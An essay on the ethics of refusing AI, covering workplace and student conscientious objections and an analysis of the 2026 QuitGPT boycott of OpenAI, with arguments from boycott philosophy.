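Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu, both professors at the Santa Fe Institute, argue in Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer* that refusal leaves people worse prepared to resist. They compare it to abstinence-only sex education, which fails to reduce teenage pregnancy. In their view, billions of people will use AI whatever the critics say, and those who know nothing about it will be easy to fool. Poorer communities will also miss out on help that privileged people already get with essays, homework and languages. Moore and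 Ogbunu want public experts, independent of the companies, to test AI systems and help communities decide whether and when to use them.

The comparison with abstinence-only sex education is a good argument against a campaign that only tells people to abstain, but a weaker one against a particular person who refuses. Abstinence-only teaching fails because teenagers who have learned nothing have sex anyway, whereas Bowman could stop using chatbots tomorrow and still understand them better than most of their users. Moore and Ogbunu also open with Jim Lee, the president of DC Comics, who has promised that the company will not support AI-generated stories or art. Lee's refusal protects paid work for writers and artists, which public understanding of AI would not do by itself.

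Another objection is that blaming users lets companies avoid responsibility. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, begin with fans who attacked Taylor Swift for allegedly using AI in a music video. They point out that researchers have calculated how much energy it takes to thank a chatbot, while chatbots suggest further questions to keep people talking. Nearly half of American workers report hiding their use of AI to avoid being judged. Maitra and colleagues want product recalls, compensation and stronger laws. They value people who refuse to use AI, but they don't expect anyone to refuse.

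They also claim that talk of personal responsibility crowds out political action, because public debate can cover only so many issues. The experiments on climate messages found at most a small effect of this kind, and sometimes none. Still, criticizing a relative for making a cartoon of himself with AI takes time that could go to writing to a legislator.

The blogger frosay makes a similar case to people who are already angry, pointing out that smartphones also depend on terrible working conditions and most critics of AI own one. Friends who use ChatGPT now and then may just see another boring new technology, and scolding them loses potential allies. Doctorow, in *Shopping isn't politics*, says much the same about policing one's allies. He contrasts private choices with the Montgomery bus boycott, whose organisers arranged car pools and legal support and kept going for 382 days until they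 won. This explains well why a boycott can do more than abstention, but his claim that going vegan won't make the meat industry treat animals better overlooks the birds a person can expect to spare by giving up chicken.

### When AI is built into everything

In the King's College London survey, 70 per cent of people thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. Suppose a woman decides to give up AI. She looks up a chemist's opening hours, and an AI summary appears above the results. Her email program offers to write her replies. Her bank uses AI to check her payments for fraud and will not say how.

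American abolitionists had the same trouble with cotton. On Lawford-Smith's view of complicity, people have a duty to avoid something only if they can do so without unreasonable hardship. The woman can ignore the email program's offer and perhaps turn it off, and she can switch to another search engine. She could also leave her bank, but the next one probably uses AI as well, and managing without a bank account would be very hard.

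What she has to avoid also depends on why she objects. The table compares three ways of meeting a language model:

| Her objection | Paying for a chatbot | Running a free model on her laptop | Seeing a summary she didn't ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without consent | Applies | Applies, though no money changes hands | Hardly applies |
| Electricity and water | Applies slightly | Applies slightly | Applies slightly |
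| Lost livelihoods | Applies if she would have paid a person | The same | Applies if it keeps her from a site that lives on visitors |
| Weakened thinking | Applies if she relies on it | The same | The same |
| Catastrophic risk | Applies | Hardly applies | Applies slightly, if the company counts her as a user |
| Encouraging others | Applies if they know | The same | Hardly applies |

If she is worried about weakened thinking, she can skip the summary and read the chemist's own page. If she objects to the electricity use, ignoring the summary achieves nothing because it has already been generated. She would need to change her search engine or persuade the company to ask before it generates anything. Kate Devlin, a researcher on the King's College London survey, argues that people need meaningful ways to consent to AI, including the ability to opt out where it matters. A refuser whose bank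 offers no such choice can still ask for one. Like parents who had only one rubella vaccine available to them, she may have to object instead of abstaining.

### Erin Maus and David Durman

At home nobody can make a person use a chatbot, but an employer often can, so refusing on principle at work is conscientious objection.

In April 2026, Erin Maus, a 34-year-old software engineer at a large technology and entertainment company in North Carolina, asked her employer to excuse her from using AI, citing environmental and ethical concerns. She practices Unitarian Universalism, which Futurism describes as a pluralistic religion rooted in the worth of every person. The company granted her request in May, according to Gizmodo's *The Pope's AI Warning Could Help Workers Seek Religious Exemptions*. She now writes and reviews her code by hand.

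David Durman, a humanist who helps researchers at the University of Kentucky prepare grant applications, asked the university's Office of Equal Opportunity in late August for a religious exemption from using AI at work. The American Humanist Association supported his request. The office approved it on 25 September, after finding that it placed no undue burden on his department. Durman objects to AI because of lost livelihoods, environmental damage and the "theft of human creativity". More personally, he says that thinking through his work and how he treats people is part of how he develops as a moral person, and that handing this over to AI undercuts his "ability to be a moral actor" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Man Granted Religious Exemption Against Using AI at Work*).

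Both relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for sincerely held religious beliefs. American law defines religion broadly. Jenny Yang, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces the rule, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* that a protected belief need not come from a church or be shared by anyone else. The agency also recognises some ethical beliefs that don't involve a god.

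An employer may refuse an accommodation that would cause "undue hardship". In 2023, in the case of a postal worker who would not work on Sundays, the Supreme Court held that the hardship must be a substantial burden in the context of the whole business. Courts had previously let employers refuse over costs that were barely more than trivial. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Employees' religious objection to using AI for work* (2026), employers will usually have to grant requests like Maus's unless they can prove "substantial increased costs".

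Nugent (2026) explains in *The right to not use AI at work* that neither exemption sets a precedent, because both employers agreed and no court ruled. Another company could refuse an identical request. If the employee sued, a judge would have to consider her beliefs, her duties and the cost to that company, and could learn little from what Kentucky did for Durman.

The rule also treats similar people differently. A colleague of Maus's might refuse AI for the same reason, its emissions, but hold no belief that a court would call religious. Title VII would probably not protect him, although he would feel just as compromised. If it costs the company nothing to let Maus work by hand, there seems to be little reason to refuse the colleague, whatever the law says. The company does need some way to distinguish him from someone who simply dislikes learning new software, but a religious test is a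 poor way to do that.

### What employers and colleagues owe an objector

An employer first has to find out what the employee is refusing. Law360's *Handling Religious Objections to AI Use* suggests asking whether she objects only to her own use or also to other people's, and whether she objects to AI that runs in the background. These questions matter morally as well as legally. If she asked the company to give up AI altogether, she would be making a political demand, and it would need an argument that persuades people who don't share her beliefs. (Law360 adds that an employee who used AI to write the request would have some explaining to do.)

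An employer can excuse an employee from using AI without agreeing with her objection. Nugent thinks Durman could take responsibility for his work by reading what an AI produced and using his own judgment. Durman would presumably answer that reviewing a finished draft takes less judgment than writing one. The university could excuse him without settling this disagreement, because it only had to decide whether he was sincere and how much difficulty the exemption would cause.

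Some of that burden may fall on colleagues. If Durman needs two days for an application that the others now finish in one, and the department quietly passes his surplus to a colleague, she has extra work because of his conscience. It would be fairer for the university to accept fewer applications from him, or to hire help. She owes him ordinary respect and shouldn't mock him for refusing, but she doesn't have to stop using AI herself.

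He has an obligation to her too. If he objects to the harm AI does to others, he shouldn't ask her to run his draft through a chatbot and tell him what it suggests. If he only wants to do his own thinking, he has no reason to object to what she does with her own drafts.

Nugent raises a harder case, in which a second humanist believes it is immoral *not* to use AI where it makes people more productive. The employer can let each work as they like until they have to write something together. It might then divide the document between them, though the second humanist may feel that the half written without AI took too long.

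Sometimes an employer should refuse an employee's request not to use AI. If a hospital's software catches dangerous prescriptions that its pharmacists miss, a pharmacist who will not look at the warnings puts patients at risk. She has a claim to other duties, if there are any, but no claim to keep dispensing without the check.

### Students who object

Universities have mostly worried about students who use AI too much. Goodman (2026) reports in *Use of AI in university coursework making it almost impossible to assess* that the share of British students using AI to help with assessments rose from 53 per cent in late 2023 to 94 per cent in late 2025. Some courses now require AI, and a few students refuse to use it. A survey at Cambridge, mentioned by Georgia Tech, found that one of their reasons was the water used to cool data centres.

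In *When students conscientiously object to using AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026), Guy Curtis of the University of Western Australia proposes that before making AI compulsory in an assessment, teachers should ask whether using it is a learning outcome or merely a tool. A history student whose instructions for making a timeline mention a chatbot can make the timeline without one. But if a course teaches students to question a chatbot and catch its mistakes, a student who never does either has not learned the skills her certificate is meant to show.

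De Fine Licht argues that if a university had to ban generative AI to avoid complicity in bad labour practices and pollution, consistency would require it to ban computers too, which is absurd. But a university would give up far more by banning computers, and that difference is relevant. It could hardly function without them, whereas it managed without chatbots until 2022. His more persuasive objection to a ban is that students with little time or money are the most likely to keep using AI in secret, on free services that protect their data badly.

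It is harder to accommodate a student who objects to using generative AI when the course is required. She might analyse transcripts of other people's conversations with a chatbot and learn to spot its errors that way. If she objects to the water AI uses, the department should give her existing transcripts, since generating new ones would use more.

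## The QuitGPT boycott: pressing other people to stop

Erin Maus and David Durman asked to be excused from using AI but left their colleagues free to use it. The organisers of QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, want as many people as possible to stop using it, and want OpenAI to change its conduct. They don't ask anyone to give up AI, and they recommend other companies' chatbots to people who quit.

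The campaign began in early February 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026). A month earlier, public records had shown that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* mentions a second grievance, which is that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) screens job applicants' résumés with a tool that runs on an OpenAI model.

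At the end of February the Pentagon gave the campaign a third reason to boycott OpenAI. It had demanded unrestricted use of the models made by Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill without human oversight, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Within hours OpenAI agreed to supply its own models for the military's classified network. Farrant reports in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that QuitGPT accused OpenAI of accepting "killer robots and mass surveillance", while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the Pentagon had shown "a deep respect for safety".

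### Four million of what?

The number of people who QuitGPT says have taken part grew more than two-hundredfold in four months. In early March, FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* set the organisers' claim beside ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. By June, when Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* covered the campaign, OpenAI had reportedly filed confidential papers for a possible stock market listing. All the totals in the table come from the organisers themselves, and what they counted changed:

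| 2026 | Claimed total | What counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 17,000 | Pledges on the website to cancel a subscription | TechRadar |
| Later in February | 700,000 | Joining on the website or sharing on social media | Tom's Guide |
| 2 March | 1.5 million | Cancelling, sharing or signing up | Farrant |
| That week | 2.5 million | Cancelling, pledging to stop or sharing | FOX 4 |
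| 10 June | 4 million | Signatures, share counts and "credible app usage data" | Tom's Guide |

Someone who shares a post about the boycott may never have used ChatGPT, or may still use it. The organisers gave their highest total, 4.5 million people, in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information. Even if all of them had been users and had left, they would have been only about one in 200 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

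The number who stopped paying is much smaller. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported in March that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions, but a few days earlier the organisers had given that figure as their total for every kind of action. In the Psst.org interview, the organisers estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org, though, introduced the interview by crediting them with getting over four million people to cancel.

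### Narrow and easy

Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian, is one of the campaign's best-known supporters. In *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, published in the Irish Examiner, he argues that the most effective boycotts have been narrow and easy, with a single clear target and good alternatives. He writes that #DeleteFacebook failed because people who quit lost their photos and groups. Cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds, and he considers the alternatives just as good.

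The marketing professor Scott Galloway's campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, at first asked people to leave ten companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Netflix (Fortune, 2026). QuitGPT's organisers say that he later turned the whole campaign towards ChatGPT, partly because of them.

The theory has some support. An article from the think tank AIER argues that the difficulty of finding a substitute explains why boycotts of one product, such as Bud Light beer, are more likely to succeed than boycotts of a store such as Target. American football fans who were angry about Colin Kaepernick's protests had nothing comparable to watch on Sundays, and the league's attendance reached a record in 2022. People are also more willing to join a boycott they expect to succeed, and they expect success when they think many others will take part, so organisers have a motive to publish large participant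 totals.

Bregman's main example doesn't fit the theory that narrow, easy boycotts work. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 had a single target, but going without buses for more than a year was hard, and segregation on them ended after federal courts ruled against it. The sugar boycott of 1791 was narrow and easy to join, but it collapsed before the slave trade ended. Ease seems to explain why people join a boycott better than it explains why companies give in. A proper test of the theory would count the narrow, easy boycotts that failed as well as those that worked.

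*Commercial Boycotting and Conscientious Breach of Contract* (Mills and Saprai, 2018) argues that a boycott works when the pressure outweighs the company's commitment to what it is doing. OpenAI loses nothing if its president stops giving away his own money. If it cancelled its agreement with the Pentagon, it would lose an important customer and might face the kind of retaliation that Anthropic did. So we should expect the boycott to influence the donations sooner than the military work.

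A boycott may put pressure on a company through its reputation as well as its sales. Van Harmelen, quoted in VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026), thinks a company like OpenAI cares about its image as much as Shell or the airline KLM does.

Leaving is also harder for some people than Bregman suggests. TechRadar points out that ChatGPT has become part of many users' work and private lives, so replacing it is more trouble than switching brands of trainers. But a chatbot lacks the network effects that keep people on Facebook.

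### Switching to a rival

On its website in February, QuitGPT recommended three services it described as more private or open-source (Confer, Alpine and Lumo) and two from larger companies (Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude). It strongly advised against Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company.

The obvious objection is that the larger companies work for the military too. Anthropic had won a $200 million Pentagon contract the previous July, and it refused two uses of its models, not military work in general. MediaPost noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon again within days of the quarrel. Farrant calls Anthropic the last major AI company not yet supplying the military's new internal network, which implies that Google already was.

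Whether switching is inconsistent depends on the objection. Someone who objects to the Brockmans' donations can pay for Claude without contradiction. So can someone who objects to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as long as Anthropic keeps to its refusal, but Gemini is harder for her to justify. A pacifist who wants no part in any military work has no reason to prefer Claude or Gemini to ChatGPT.

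Switching makes no sense for someone who objects to the whole industry. In September, Marcus (2026) called for a boycott of every company's models in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, arguing that the leading laboratories are knowingly doing something dangerous without the public's consent. He cites an Anthropic employee's statement that the company does not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent AI. By contrast, QuitGPT's organisers say they are "not an anti-AI movement", and Bregman uses AI tools every day.

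QuitGPT gave many reasons for its narrow boycott. Besides the donations and ICE, its website blamed OpenAI for users' psychotic episodes, emotional dependence on chatbots, advertising and damage to the environment. Ethical Consumer's *ChatGPT* also cites technology that OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, have provided to the Israeli military. Google also runs large data centres and sells advertising, so people who left ChatGPT for all of these reasons would have to check any replacement for the same problems.

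A boycotter might reply that she is trying to change what companies do, not to find a blameless one. Moving $20 a month from OpenAI to Anthropic penalises one company and rewards the other, and shows other AI companies that refusing the Pentagon brought in customers. Abstaining from both would not show them this. This is a good reason to switch, but it commits her to leaving Anthropic too if it gives up the position she rewarded. Her subscription also helps pay for everything else Anthropic does.

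Bregman tells people on the free version to delete the app because their conversations "still feed the machine". But OpenAI pays for the computing behind every free answer, so a free user who quits saves the company some money, though it also has one fewer user to show investors and advertisers.

### What changed after the Pentagon deal

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives the most detailed figures on what users did, from the market research firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often as the day before. Over the first four days, average daily deletions were about three times the previous month's. QuitGPT's organisers report an increase of almost 600 per cent. We can't work out how many people left from these figures because they don't include the normal number of deletions.

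The number of Americans using the app fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday and another 5 per cent on the Sunday, but was still only 2 per cent below the previous week's level. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3 per cent on the Monday. One-star reviews multiplied, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported damage to ChatGPT's reputation with consumers.

Claude gained a great deal by comparison. It reached first place in American app downloads that Saturday, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), and its in-app subscription revenue rose by about a quarter on each of two successive days. But ChatGPT had 60 times as many mobile users, so Claude's audience would have grown by 60 per cent if only 1 per cent of ChatGPT's had moved to it.

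It is also unclear how much of this QuitGPT caused. Claude's American downloads jumped by 37 per cent on the Friday, when the news was that Anthropic had refused the Pentagon. Many people may have wanted to support Anthropic or to try an app that was in the headlines. Some who deleted ChatGPT had presumably read about the deal but never heard of the boycott. Downloads of Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also grew faster than usual. All of these figures cover only the few days when anger was at its height.

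The effect on revenue is easier to bound. If 200,000 people each stop paying $20 a month, OpenAI loses

200,000 × $20 × 12 = $48 million a year

MediaPost puts OpenAI's revenue for the previous year at $13.1 billion, so the lost yearly revenue is less than 0.4 per cent of the total. The loss is about twice what the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc., although they gave their own money and the company bears the loss. The organisers claim that the cancellations took $1.5 billion off OpenAI's market value. OpenAI had no share price, so this figure must be an estimate. It implies that each dollar of lost yearly revenue reduced the company's value by about $31.

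### Brockman and the second super PAC

The most plausible concession came in the autumn. Brockman and his wife had also promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against candidates who want stricter regulation of AI. On 1 October, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that they had given $25 million and would not give the rest.

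QuitGPT had demanded since February that OpenAI's executives stop funding this group, and its organisers had campaigned against the group directly. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* lists senators, members of Congress and candidates who have promised to refuse the group's support, and names several of the more than 50 organisations behind the pledge.

But Yildirim describes many other sources of pressure and does not mention QuitGPT. The public had turned against AI and data centres. OpenAI employees gave more than $200,000 to a super PAC opposing Leading the Future, and about a hundred Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse Leading the Future's money.

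Brockman told colleagues in a June message that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". The report of the employees' donations came in July and the campaign workers' letter in September, so neither can have prompted that message, though they may have helped to keep him to it. The boycott began in February and could have contributed. He also wrote that he felt terrible that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here", which suggests pressure from inside the company. QuitGPT's organisers say they encourage employees to speak up, so the boycott may have influenced him through employees, but nobody has shown that it did.

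The decision also falls short of what QuitGPT asked for. Brockman has not promised to stop giving to Trump, and OpenAI still has its agreement with the Pentagon, although the organisers report that Altman told employees he had handled it badly.

### Hussain's charge of vigilantism

On what Mills and Saprai call the orthodox view of boycotts, people may cancel a subscription because they dislike what the company's president does with his money, just as they may cancel it because they find the product dull or too expensive. The philosopher Waheed Hussain attacked this view in *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012). *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, by Fink and Schubert, summarises and criticises Hussain's paper.

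Hussain was concerned with people who buy or refuse to buy in order to give others an incentive to change, not with those who only want to avoid complicity or express a view. He argued that anyone who sets out to change other people's behaviour is using power over how society develops, and that the process matters as well as the result. If a rich man bribes officials to spend more on health care for the poor, the spending may be an improvement, but he has still done wrong. Buying power is also unequal, so when customers use it to settle public questions, the wealthy have more say than the poor.

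He therefore set six conditions, which QuitGPT meets unevenly:

| Hussain's condition | QuitGPT |
|---|---|
| It deprives nobody of basic liberties | Doubtful, because it penalises political donations |
| It advances a reasonable idea of the common good | Yes on surveillance and weapons, less clearly on who may fund Trump |
| The formal democratic process has not already dealt with the issue | Mixed, because the donations are legal and an elected government wants the military work |
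| The process behind it is representative and deliberative | Weak, since it began with a small group of activists, some of them anonymous |
| It produces standards that could become law | Yes on surveillance and weapons, hardly on donations to one politician |
| It raises awareness and puts the issue before legislators | Yes |

The boycott has the most trouble with the first condition. American courts protect donations to super PACs as political speech. The boycott leaves Brockman free to donate but tries to make doing so expensive. In February the organisers demanded an end to all donations to "Trump, Republicans, and their Big Tech SuperPAC". A supporter should ask whether she would accept a boycott that lasted until a company's executives stopped giving to Democrats. If not, she must find a relevant difference between the two cases to satisfy universalizability. She might say that nobody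 should spend millions on choosing who regulates his own industry, whichever party benefits. In the Psst.org interview the organisers no longer mentioned Republicans in general, which brings their demand closer to that principle.

Fink and Schubert reject Hussain's position for three reasons. The first is that a person could escape all six conditions by changing her motive. Two customers leave ChatGPT, one in protest and the other because Claude writes better code. OpenAI loses $20 a month from each, yet under Hussain's conditions only the protester has to consider the common good and the democratic process. If she stopped caring about politics, she would be free of these duties, but it is hard to believe that this would make her a better person.

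Their second objection is that wanting to change society is different from changing it. One cancellation has almost no effect on a company of OpenAI's size, so Hussain's worry about power does not apply to the person who cancels. This seems right, but his argument still applies to the organisers. Their first Instagram post drew 20 million views, so it is reasonable to ask who chose the demands and whether anybody can challenge them.

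Finally, Fink and Schubert accuse Hussain of inconsistency. He exempted ordinary shopping from his conditions because markets make people better off only if customers respond to price and quality. But he also admitted that ordinary shopping transforms society, building new towns and destroying old kinds of work, so his premises seem to imply both that the conditions apply to it and that they don't. Hussain can give a fairly good answer, that the conditions are the rule and the benefits of markets justify an exception. He would then have to explain why a boycott that did enough good could not justify an exception too.

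Hussain's requirement that boycotters defer to the democratic process has less authority where people are shut out of that process. Segregation on Montgomery's buses was the law, so the formal process had dealt with the issue, but it had also kept most Black citizens from voting. QuitGPT's organisers could argue that super PAC money corrupts the process today. Their complaint would be weaker than the Montgomery boycotters', because QuitGPT's supporters could vote in the 2026 midterm elections.

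MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, accept Hussain's word and defend what they call "market vigilantism". They treat threats to withhold purchases as one of many ways to try to change the world for the better, alongside activism, volunteering and donations. On that approach, QuitGPT has to meet the standards we apply to a demonstration or a charity appeal, and nobody expects the organisers of a march to represent the whole electorate. The philosopher Caleb Pickard similarly defends a broad permission to buy for moral reasons. The comparison with a march works well for QuitGPT's few hundred thousand cancellations, but it would work less well if a handful of large corporate customers threatened to leave OpenAI unless it backed their preferred candidates.

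### Boycotts as punishment

The organisers described the boycott partly as a punishment. They wanted to "make an example of ChatGPT" and to warn companies helping ICE that "their actions will not go unpunished". Mills and Saprai cite the philosopher Linda Radzik's *Boycotts and the Social Enforcement of Justice* (2017) for two worries about private citizens enforcing justice this way. Thousands of separate decisions may add up to a penalty out of proportion to the wrong, and boycotters may act on evidence that no fair procedure would accept.

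The penalty has been small so far, at well under 1 per cent of revenue. The organisers have said what would end the boycott, which many organisers never do. In February they promised to stop when the donations stopped, but they later added that OpenAI must refuse to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. The new demand may be justified, since the Pentagon deal came after they set the first terms. Still, a company has less reason to give way if it can't tell when the pressure will end.

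The penalty also falls partly on the wrong people. OpenAI says Brockman supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and some employees who would suffer if the company shrank have given money to oppose Leading the Future. Mills and Saprai note that a company may respond to a boycott by dismissing workers and continuing the practice that prompted it.

The campaign has a mixed record on evidence. Bregman calls Brockman Trump's largest donor of the last election cycle. QuitGPT was more careful in the small print on its website, explaining that the Brockmans gave the most in MAGA Inc.'s latest filing, but that the company Crypto.com gave $30 million over all of 2025. The résumé tool is real, though TechRadar describes ChatGPT's connection with ICE as possibly tenuous.

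The choice of OpenAI as the target is easier to defend as pressure than as punishment. The campaign's website conceded that Musk's AI company is "way worse" but explained that hardly anyone uses its chatbot. The campaign chose OpenAI partly because the company was losing money and market share. A campaigner who wants results should choose a target that is likely to give in, but it would be unjust for a judge to sentence the lesser offender because he was easier to hurt.

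### Must someone who agrees join in?

Mills and Saprai argue that people are permitted to boycott, which is a weaker claim than that they must. They don't want the permission to depend on results, because then a person's freedom to boycott would depend on how many others joined her, and she would need to know a lot about the company's finances and intentions to tell whether she was doing right. They base the permission on conscience and integrity instead, so it also covers people who expect to achieve nothing, such as the MediaPost columnist who cancelled a $20 subscription without believing that OpenAI would listen.

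Mills and Saprai go further and defend a limited legal right to break a contract on grounds of conscience when a customer learns only after signing that the company behaves badly. A monthly subscriber doesn't need this right, but it might matter to a small business that had paid for a year in advance.

For someone who shares the objection, there is a case for a duty as well. Suppose that 200,000 cancellations raised the chance that Brockman would withhold $25 million by five percentage points. The average cancellation would then have an expected effect of

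0.05 × $25,000,000 / 200,000 = $6.25

less in political donations. The five points are a guess, but $6.25 is a good return on ten seconds. Bregman's claim that leaving is easy therefore does more than predict that people will join, because if he is right, it also takes away their main excuse for staying. Cullity's participatory reasons apply too, since a group is already acting and nobody would have to begin alone.

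These considerations support a duty to stop paying OpenAI for people who agree with the campaign and can switch without much trouble. They don't apply equally to everyone who agrees. A freelance programmer whose tools depend on ChatGPT may need months to move, and an OpenAI engineer who shares the objection could do more by organising her colleagues. Someone who already campaigns for a law against autonomous weapons can fairly claim to be doing her part, but that is a weak reason not to cancel as well, since cancelling takes about ten seconds.

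Joining the boycott goes further than cancelling a subscription. A woman who cancels and tells nobody withholds the same $240 a year as one who signs the petition, but she adds much less pressure if the boycott works mainly through OpenAI's reputation. Bregman asks people who leave to tell at least one other person why. She could do that, or write to OpenAI, without endorsing QuitGPT's demands, and she may have good reason not to endorse them. For example, she might be appalled by the Pentagon deal and still think that Greg Brockman should be free to give his money to any candidate he likes. QuitGPT may count her anyway if she deletes the app, since its total draws partly on app usage data.
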